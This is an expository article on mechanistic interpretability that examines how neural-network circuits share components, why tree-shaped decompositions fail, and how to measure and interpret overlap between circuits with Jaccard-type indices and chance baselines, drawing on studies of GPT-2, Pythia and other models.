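# Components Shared by Several Neural Network Circuits, and the Limits of Tree-Shaped Decompositions

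## Circuits, components and two kinds of tree

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network, change some of them and observe the effects. They usually hope to find a circuit, a small set of the network's parts, together with their connections, that produces one particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

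Researchers mostly look for circuits one behaviour at a time, but different circuits often contain the same parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models, and found that circuits made of large parts had most of those parts in common, whether or not the tasks were related. This sharing makes it hard to say what a part does or which behaviour it should be attributed to. Arranging the network as a tree would give every part exactly one place, but "tree" can mean two different things here, and a network with shared parts may fit neither without modification.

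### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a transformed version of the information there to the current position. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.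 The numbers in the middle are called neurons. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 blocks.

What matters for sharing is the way the components combine. A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Writing h₀ for the vector that enters the first layer, and A and M for what the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer add, the stream after three layers is

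h₃ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + (A₃ + M₃)

Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. A head in layer 10 can therefore use something that a head in layer 1 wrote, with no help from the layers in between. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this in terms of "virtual weights". Every component reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Multiply the writing matrix of an early component by the reading matrix of a later one and the product behaves like a direct wire between the two. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, which changes the size of the contributions but not the basic picture.)

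A transformer is a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are components, and an arrow runs from each component to every later one that can read its output, so the arrows never form a loop. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has arrows to 132 heads in later layers, all 12 MLP blocks and the final output, which makes 145 possible consumers. Most of these connections will carry little information on any given task, but the architecture doesn't restrict a component to a single consumer.

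Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into nodes. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if each node is a head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each node is a single MLP neuron.

### Circuits, and one worked example

A circuit, in these terms, is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the arrows. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word for image-recognition networks and used features as the nodes. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that stands for something recognisable, like a curve or a dog's head. Later work on language models often uses heads and MLP blocks as nodes instead.

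The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that GPT-2 Small rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56. This is the gap between the two names' raw scores, before the model converts scores into probabilities, and it measures how strongly the model prefers the right name.

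They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three of the classes do the main work:

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and turn the next group of heads away from John.
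- *Name mover heads* also act at the end. They attend to the name that is left, Mary, and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second route for the signal about the repeated name. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Backup name movers take over the copying when researchers remove the regular ones.

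The induction heads are a first example of the problem. Earlier work had shown that they continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared once and "A" appears again, the model uses the heads to predict "B". In the IOI circuit, their output instead points to the place where John first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this, but they concluded that a component's main function "does not always give a full picture".

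The crudest way to test whether a head belongs in the circuit is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what breaks. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Later components may depend on the usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes an average. They computed their averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain position but removes information about which name is repeated.

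Ablation can also test a whole circuit, by measuring how much of the behaviour survives when every head outside the circuit is ablated. For the IOI circuit, 87% of the logit difference survived. That is a good score, but Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running. Removing any one block after the first did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore account only for the attention side of IOI, and the MLP blocks contain an unknown amount of shared machinery.

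Activation patching is a more targeted test. The researcher runs the model on a clean sentence and on a corrupted one with a different right answer, then copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the model's preference for Mary drops, that component carried information the answer depended on. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI work, does this only along chosen connections, so it can separate a head's effect on the name movers from its effects elsewhere.

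Patching every component in turn takes a separate run for each, which gets expensive. Attribution scores are the cheap substitute. In the simplest version,

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

where the gradient says how fast the quantity of interest, here the logit difference, changes as the activation changes. It is a straight-line guess at what patching would have shown. Its attraction is that one calculation scores all the components at once, and its weakness is that networks are not straight lines. Li and Subramani used a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one.

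Researchers still use IOI as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reran it on GPT-2 Small and reported 79.7% accuracy. This may be lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3% because of a difference in scoring. They compared only the two names, so an answer could count as correct even if the model ranked another word above both.

### Units with several meanings

Many units inside networks, unlike the components described so far, do not have a single job. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to, or takes part in, several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was responding to a subtle likeness between cats and cars, and it wasn't. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single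 connection between them could relate any of 25 pairs of meanings.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked through the smallest possible case, where a single unit stores two features, x₁ and x₂, as h = x₁ − x₂. The readout for x₁ is h with negative values replaced by zero, and the readout for x₂ is −h treated the same way. When only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the readout is (1, 0). When only the second is present, h is −1 and the readout is (0, 1). Both of these are correct, but when both features are present they cancel, so h is 0 and the readout is (0, 0) instead of (1, 1).

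Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur in one out of ten thousand, and a unit that is wrong that rarely may well be worth having. The same toy models could also compute in superposition, not just store features in it, which is more worrying for anyone who wants each component to have one function.

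Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Polysemanticity does not prove it either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways in which a neuron or an attention head could come to have several meanings. In one of them, the features are perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons, so a neuron can have several meanings without superposition.

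A component that belongs to two circuits isn't necessarily polysemantic. It might perform one operation that both tasks need, such as copying a name, or two unrelated operations, one for each task. The list of each circuit's components would be the same in both cases.

### Where a shared component belongs

A small network with five components (a, b, c, d and s) illustrates the difficulty. In task 1, a and s feed b, which produces the answer. In task 2, c and s feed d, which produces the answer. Both tasks use s, so it is unclear where s belongs.

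In a nested grouping, any two groups are either disjoint or one inside the other, like folders on a computer. The two circuits, {a, b, s} and {c, d, s}, share s, but neither contains the other, so a nested grouping cannot include both.

One could assign s to task 1, which gives the groups {a, b, s} and {c, d}. These don't overlap, but the second is no longer a working circuit, and ablating the first to switch off task 1 will also damage task 2. Or s could have its own group, next to {a, b} and {c, d}. Then neither task's circuit is among the groups, and a reader has to be told separately that each task also needs s. A less strict version puts s in the trunk and the two pairs on branches, and treats each circuit as the trunk plus one branch. This always works for two tasks, but it can fail for three. If task 3 shares a component with task 2 but doesn't use s, then s no longer belongs in the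 trunk, and no tree with a single copy of each component can place every component above exactly the tasks that use it.

A path tree is a computational graph rewritten so that every node except the final output feeds exactly one other node. It depends on how the nodes are wired, not on which tasks they belong to. In the toy network, s feeds both b and d, so the tree needs two copies of s, one for each. It also needs four copies of the input, one for each route from the input to an answer. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure of this kind, called Treeify.

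The copying does not change the output, provided that all copies of the input hold the same value, but the rewritten network has six components where the real one has five. The two copies of s have the same weights, and training could not have shaped them separately. Ablating the physical component s removes both copies. To disturb only the copy that feeds b, a researcher has to intervene on the connection from s to b and leave the connection from s to d alone.

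A network can pass either of these tests and fail the other. Suppose we rewire the example so that a feeds b, c feeds d, and both b and d feed s, which produces the output for both tasks. Setting the input aside, every component now has one consumer, so the network is already a path tree. But the circuits are still {a, b, s} and {c, d, s}, which are not nested. In a network with a single task where s feeds both a and b, there is only one circuit, so the grouping is trivially nested, but s has two consumers, so the path tree requires a copy of it.

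Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a directed acyclic graph. A node in such a graph may have any number of consumers, and two subgraphs may overlap in any way, so a tree of either kind is an additional assumption. The IOI circuit covers a single task, yet even on its own it breaks the path-tree rule, because its four S-inhibition heads feed the three name movers.

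## Measuring the overlap between two circuits

Whether two circuits fit into a tree depends on which parts they share. Researchers usually measure this overlap by treating each circuit as a set of either components or edges (the connections between components) and computing one number for how much the two sets have in common. The number is easy to misread because it depends on how large the circuits are, and because a second search for the same circuit often returns a different set.

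### The Jaccard index and its chance level

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union, or IoU. For circuits A and B,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J of two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The toy circuits {a, b, s} and {c, d, s} have one component in common out of five, so J = 0.2. Intersection over minimum (IoM) instead divides the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit. Both toy circuits have three components, so their IoM is 1/3.

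Two pairs of circuits can have the same Jaccard index J but different IoM if the circuits in one pair differ in size. Suppose A has 4 components, B has 12, and B contains all of A. Then J = 4/12 = 0.33 and IoM = 1. Two circuits of 8 components with 4 in common also have J = 4/12 = 0.33, but their IoM is 4/8 = 0.5. The Jaccard index therefore doesn't distinguish the first pair, which a nested grouping could include, from the second, which it could not.

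An overlap also needs a comparison with chance. Suppose a model has N components and each circuit is a random selection of a fraction p of them. A given component falls in both circuits with probability p², so the circuits share about p²N components. Each circuit has pN components, and the union has 2pN − p²N, because adding the two sizes counts the shared components twice. Therefore

J ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

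Two random circuits that each hold 10% of the components have, by chance, a Jaccard index of about 0.1/1.9 = 0.053. At 5% the chance level is 0.026, and at 50% it is 0.33. For circuits that hold different fractions p and q, the chance level is pq / (p + q − pq).

A low Jaccard index can still reflect far more overlap than expected by chance. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares sets of ten attention heads, using the exact probabilities for random draws (the hypergeometric distribution). By the same calculation, two random sets of ten from GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have only about a 2% chance of sharing three or more heads. Two such sets that share exactly three heads have a Jaccard index of 0.18.

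But an index above this baseline doesn't show that two tasks are related, because the baseline assumes that every component is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose a model has 100 components, and a search method draws each circuit's ten components from the same 20 highly active ones, whatever the task. Two unrelated circuits would then have an index of about 0.33, well above the baseline of 0.053.

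Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, compared the overlaps between their circuits with those between random selections. They extracted circuits from GPT-2 made up of individual parameters, the numbers in the weight matrices. The tasks ranged from facts about categories ("A cat is a kind of animal") to grammar and statements about risk aversion. Circuits that kept 5% of the parameters shared 13 to 18% of their contents, compared with 5% for a random selection. These percentages are shares of one circuit, and the equivalent Jaccard indices are 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.026 by chance.

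Circuits with 50% of the parameters overlapped by 58 to 61%, against 50% by chance. Whether these large circuits overlap more than the small ones depends on how overlap is corrected for chance. The small circuits overlap at roughly three times the chance rate, and the large ones at only 1.2 times. But the large circuits are 16 to 22% of the way from chance to complete overlap, and the small ones only 8 to 14%. Readers therefore need both the raw overlap and the chance baseline.

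### Overlap and performance on string edits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared circuits for tasks that are related in known ways. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit a sequence of symbols. *Copy* returns the sequence unchanged, *echo* adds its last symbol again at the end, and *repeat* writes the whole sequence twice. *Reverse* puts its symbols in the opposite order, *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols, and *shift* moves the first symbol to the end. The other four operations take two sequences and either join them or delete one.

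To find the circuit for an operation, Mondorf and colleagues froze the model and learned a mask, a set of switches with one for each number in the output vectors of the attention and MLP modules. A switch can take any value between 0 and 1 early in training, but the procedure gradually forces it to either 0 or 1. The training objective rewards agreement with the full model's output and penalises the number of switches left on. Numbers that were switched off were replaced with their averages for that task (mean ablation). They checked the method on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose circuits are known, and it recovered those circuits exactly.

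Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and an IoM of around 0.60.

The meaning of these figures depends on the sizes of the circuits. The copy circuit keeps about 13% of the activations, and the circuit for *prepend*, which puts the second of two sequences before the first, keeps 39%. Chance alone would give this pair an index of 0.11, and the index would reach only 0.34 even if the prepend circuit contained the whole copy circuit. An index of 0.25 for this pair would mean that the prepend circuit contains nearly four-fifths of the copy circuit, but two circuits the size of prepend would have an index of 0.24 by chance.

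A circuit's size depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses. When Mondorf and colleagues varied the penalty, the copy circuit held from 2% to 30% of the activations. The smallest version reproduced the model's behaviour badly, but all versions with 13% or more scored at least 0.94 out of 1. The repeat circuit grew from 20% to 65% as they weakened the penalty from the setting they used to the lowest one they tried. Weakening the penalty this much is enough to raise the overlap expected by chance between the copy and repeat circuits from 0.09 to 0.26.

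Circuits that overlap more are not always better at each other's tasks, as reverse, swap and shift show. The swap circuit gets 27% of reverse examples and 7% of shift examples right, and the other four combinations of one circuit with another's task score 1% or less. The repeat circuit gets 90% on copy, but the copy circuit can't do repeat. A symmetric measure such as the Jaccard index can't capture this difference, because its value is the same in both directions.

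A circuit's performance on another task can also be a misleading measure of overlap. Mondorf and colleagues found that the copy circuit's agreement with the full model on the swap task was 0.64 when averaged over the whole output, but most symbols are the same whether the model copies or swaps. At the positions where the right answers differ, agreement was 0.01.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping everything that was in either one. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do echo, but their union got 78% right. They take such results as a sign of some modularity. But the union is also bigger than either circuit, and therefore closer to the full model, which gets 99.9% on echo. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to one of the circuits instead would show how much of the gain comes from size.

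Merging could also destroy an ability. Merging with the swap circuit cut the reverse circuit's score on its own task from 96% to 45%, and the repeat circuit's from 86% to zero. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added components push the activations towards those of a different task. A circuit's behavior thus depends on which components it leaves out, and an index of shared components does not measure this.

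### One task, several circuits

An overlap between two tasks is only meaningful if each task has a reasonably definite circuit. The string-edit results are mixed on this point. Five searches for the prepend circuit with different random seeds all returned the same set, but replacing mean ablation with zero ablation gave circuits of similar size with notably different contents.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a small set of edges that could perform the IOI task with every other edge set to zero. They then searched for an alternative set, with a penalty on reusing edges from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both favoured the right name on every test sentence, yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Chen and colleagues describe this small overlap as close to chance, but it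 is about twice the 46 or so edges that random sets of the same sizes would share. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits that each scored above 91% had indices of 0.05 to 0.11.

These pairs overlap so little partly because the penalty pushed them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 (0.3%) appeared in all 20 circuits. This overlap is small but more than chance would predict, since twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common.

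The few edges that recur are also important. In the version with the penalty, all 20 circuits shared 11 edges, and those 11 alone still produced the right name over 90% of the time. Three of them, which run from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, produced it 86.7% of the time. Removing these three from the IOI circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance. In a circuit of a thousand edges, three shared edges barely affect the Jaccard index.

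Chen and colleagues nevertheless deny that the three edges are indispensable. When they split IOI into two halves by the order of the names, they found sparse, accurate circuits for each half that avoided all three edges. For the undivided task, a search that excluded these edges never found a circuit above 80%. The evidence that edges are interchangeable is strong for most of the IOI circuit but weaker for these three, because whether they can be replaced depends on whether IOI counts as one task or two.

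Choices that should make no difference also changed the results. ACDC, a common search method, goes through the edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely affects the output. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC when they changed the order in which it visited the heads, and from a gradient-based method when they changed the names in the sentences.

### Different edges, same behaviour

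Two circuits for the same task could still work differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task that needs only copying. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models in graded sizes. This gave 75 circuits.

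The table gives the mean Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same band and from different bands. The chance levels follow from the formula above.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance level | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
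| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In every model, circuits from the same band are slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable. From structure alone, one might conclude that the models process rare and common words with partly different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing edges are specialised. They added the edges unique to one band to the edges common to all five conditions. Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band, but in Pythia-1.4B these edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the models, the gain on the other bands was between 81 and 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Most of these edges were also unstable, with 87 to 93% appearing in only one of the three runs. Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization".

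The circuits from the five conditions shared a substantial core, which was larger than their strict intersection. Edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Edges present in at least three closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. A strict intersection can miss most of what circuits have in common because each run may leave out a different part.

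A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect real specialisation. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue meant copying from the prompt and the other meant answering from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the same pipeline found both structural and functional differences in those six models.

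The circuits in the main study weren't fully interchangeable either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry was mostly reversed, but the edges specific to one band again helped on the others.

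The same-band column gives a realistic ceiling for the overlap between two tasks. Two searches for the same copying circuit in Pythia-1.4B had an index of only 0.385, so an index of 0.37 between two different tasks would be weak evidence that the model handles them differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar range for variants of a single task, with mean indices of 0.30 to 0.66 for circuits made of the top 5% of edges, compared with a chance level of 0.026.

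### Same head, different signals

A comparison can also make the opposite error, counting a component as shared when the circuits use it differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt. For each head in a circuit, it looks for the contributions from earlier components that made the head attend where it did. It calls each contribution a signal and identifies it by the component that wrote it and the direction in activation space along which the head read it. In the paper's comparison, two circuits match only to the extent that they use the same signals.

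They applied this to IOI sentences with 15 wordings and both name orders. If John gives Mary the drink, Mary is the indirect object, and her name comes first in "Mary and John went to the store" and second in "John and Mary went to the store". In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clearly separated clusters, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters grouped by wording. An "IOI circuit" averaged over many prompts may therefore combine several different circuits, and its overlap with another task's circuit could change with the mix of sentences.

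Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, appears in GPT-2 Small's circuits for both name orders but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A count of shared components would include this head without showing that difference.

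The descriptions of these signals are tentative. A language model wrote and graded them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 Small signals passed the test for having a reliable description. The clustering doesn't depend on the descriptions, and it agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that name order affects which edges GPT-2 needs. The method explains why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's output.

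### What to report alongside an overlap

Interpreting the overlap between two tasks' circuits requires knowing how closely repeated searches for the same task agree. Suppose a researcher extracts circuits for two tasks, each with 5% of a model's edges, and finds a Jaccard index of 0.35, where chance would give 0.026. If repeated searches for either task agree with one another at 0.40, the overlap between the tasks is 87% of the way from chance to the overlap within a task. If the repeated searches agree at 0.90, it is only 37% of the way. Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share about 78% of their heads, but they used a single extraction per task, as Makou and colleagues point out.

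Repeated searches can also improve the circuits. When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in most runs, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. Repeats should vary the data and any arbitrary settings as well as the random seed, because Mondorf and colleagues' method gave identical results across seeds but different results across types of ablation.

A comparison should report both circuit sizes alongside the index, and also the IoM if the sizes differ much. If the method has a threshold or penalty that sets circuit size, the comparison should cover several settings and give the chance level for each.

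The measured overlap can change completely with the unit of analysis. A circuit with the edges a→b and c→d has the same four components as one with the edges a→c and b→d, but the two share no edges. In Li and Subramani's Gemma-2 models, component circuits found by one attribution method had indices of 0.62 to 1.00 for every pair of tasks, while neuron circuits had indices of at most 0.19 except for one closely related pair. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, computes the index for both edges and components. It treats overlap between tasks as "established evidence of shared computation", which is too strong a claim for component counts, given the name mover that Franco and colleagues describe.

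The choice of unit also affects the results when a circuit is tested. Researchers often leave all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components intact, including edges that the search rejected. Under that test, the edges common to all five of Makou and colleagues' conditions scored between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the model. With only the selected edges intact, they scored between 0.12 and 0.62, so the looser test alone would have made the strict intersection look more complete than it was.

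Finally, researchers can run each circuit on the other task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this test alongside the Jaccard index, because a circuit may support a second task even when it shares few edges with that task's own circuit. The paper divides the circuit's score on the other task by the score of that task's own circuit, so a ratio of 1 means the two circuits perform the task equally well. The ratio becomes unstable when the task's own circuit scores close to zero, so readers also need the undivided scores.

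## Testing whether a shared component does the same work in each task

Two circuits can overlap heavily for at least two reasons. The tasks may share an algorithm, so that a head that copies a name in one task copies a colour in the other. Or both tasks may depend on components that the model needs for almost any prompt, such as MLP blocks that turn tokens into more useful vectors.

If two tasks share an algorithm, they should have more components in common than unrelated tasks do, and each shared component should play a matching role in both. If the shared components are general-purpose, they should also appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks, and removing them should damage every task about equally. A single circuit can contain both kinds of component.

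### Copying a name and copying a colour

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) makes the best-known case for a shared algorithm. It compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The prompts for the two tasks look quite different, but in both the model has to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

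They traced each circuit backwards with path patching. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, then the heads that most affected those, and so on, keeping roughly the top 2% at each stage. As in the original IOI work, they traced only attention heads.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads |
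| Guide the copying | Three inhibition heads turn the mover heads away from the repeated name | Three "content gatherer" heads tell the mover heads which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower the wrong answer's score | One negative mover head | No head with much effect |

The two circuits contain 32 different heads between them and share 25 of these, or 78%. This percentage is their Jaccard index, which would be about 4% for two random circuits of these sizes. The seven heads found in only one circuit are the three inhibition heads, the negative mover and the three content gatherers.

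Merullo and colleagues also tested what the heads do by stopping the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy on Colored Objects fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 49.9%. The two strongest mover heads for Colored Objects, which account for 28% and 13% of the logit difference, are also movers in IOI, although the order of importance differs.

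GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but was correct only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the model has one circuit for choosing among alternatives, giving these heads the right attention pattern should fix the errors. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

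The rise in accuracy is limited evidence, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong colours would favour the right one even if the rest of the circuit did nothing. The effect on the mover heads is more convincing, because the researchers did not intervene on them directly. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

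Circuits for different tasks don't necessarily share many components. The circuit for giving a plausible end year for an event, given its start year, had 18 components, of which four were also in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, and four of them, all mover heads, were in both the Colored Objects and IOI circuits.

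The capitals result complicates the idea of a shared algorithm. The mover heads are also used in a task with no list of options and no repeated word, which makes them look like general copying machinery. IOI and Colored Objects would then differ from other copying tasks in how earlier heads steer the movers, but those steering heads are the ones the two circuits don't share. Both circuits fit the description "find the repeated word and use it to decide what to copy", but the repeated word signals what to avoid in IOI and where to look in Colored Objects.

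The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI with the top ten for Colored Objects, and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. A larger model may have more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can rely on different heads of the same kind.

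### Continuing numbers and months

A shared component's roles are easier to compare when the tasks are more alike. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied three tasks in which the model must continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months. They limited all three to 1 to 12 so that each month corresponds to a number, and placed the sequences inside short sentences about, for example, when people were born. To find a circuit, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered the logit difference below 80% of its original value.

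Several heads in GPT-2 Small appeared in all three circuits. Three of these were head 4 in layer 4, head 11 in layer 7 and head 1 in layer 9. Removing any one of the three cut the logit difference by 28% to 73%, depending on the head and the task.

Lan and colleagues used mixed prompts to test what some of these heads respond to. When the months in a prompt were in order but the numerals were shuffled, head 4 in layer 4 linked months to months but not numerals to numerals. It therefore seems to detect members of an ordered sequence, not just words of the same type. Head 11 in layer 7 passes this information to the end of the prompt, and head 1 in layer 9 attends to the latest member and promotes the one after it. For most prompts, the right answer became the model's leading prediction only after the MLP block in layer 9, and removing that block reduced the logit difference by more than 90%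 on every task.

Llama-2-7B, a much larger model from Meta, has heads with attention patterns similar to those in GPT-2 Small. Removing the one that resembles GPT-2 Small's layer 9 head reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than a list of common components, because the heads' roles match across tasks and partly across models.

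Removing the heads of any one of the three circuits from Llama-2-7B made it fail on 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. Lan and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But the comparison covers only prompts about numbers, so it does not rule out that the model needs these heads for every prompt.

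### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani included tasks with little in common to tell these cases apart. The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions (Boolean Logic), IOI, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

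For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every component and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains every component that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then measured three properties:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

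specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit

Reuse measures consistency across a task's examples. If each example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are typically in the task's circuit, reuse is 90%. The control set in the second formula has the same number of heads and MLP blocks as S but comes from outside it, to account for the damage that any removal of that size would do. Suppose removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the circuits of the other five tasks lowers it by an average of 55. The specificity gap is then 5 points, so the "addition circuit" has little to do with addition in particular.

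They applied two attribution methods to components and, separately, to individual MLP neurons. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) computes attribution scores from averaged gradients. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified backward pass that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
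|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

In component circuits, nearly the same components recur from one example of a task to the next, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In neuron circuits, most of the neurons in an example's circuit recur in fewer than half of the other examples, but the few that recur more often matter more for that task than for others. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

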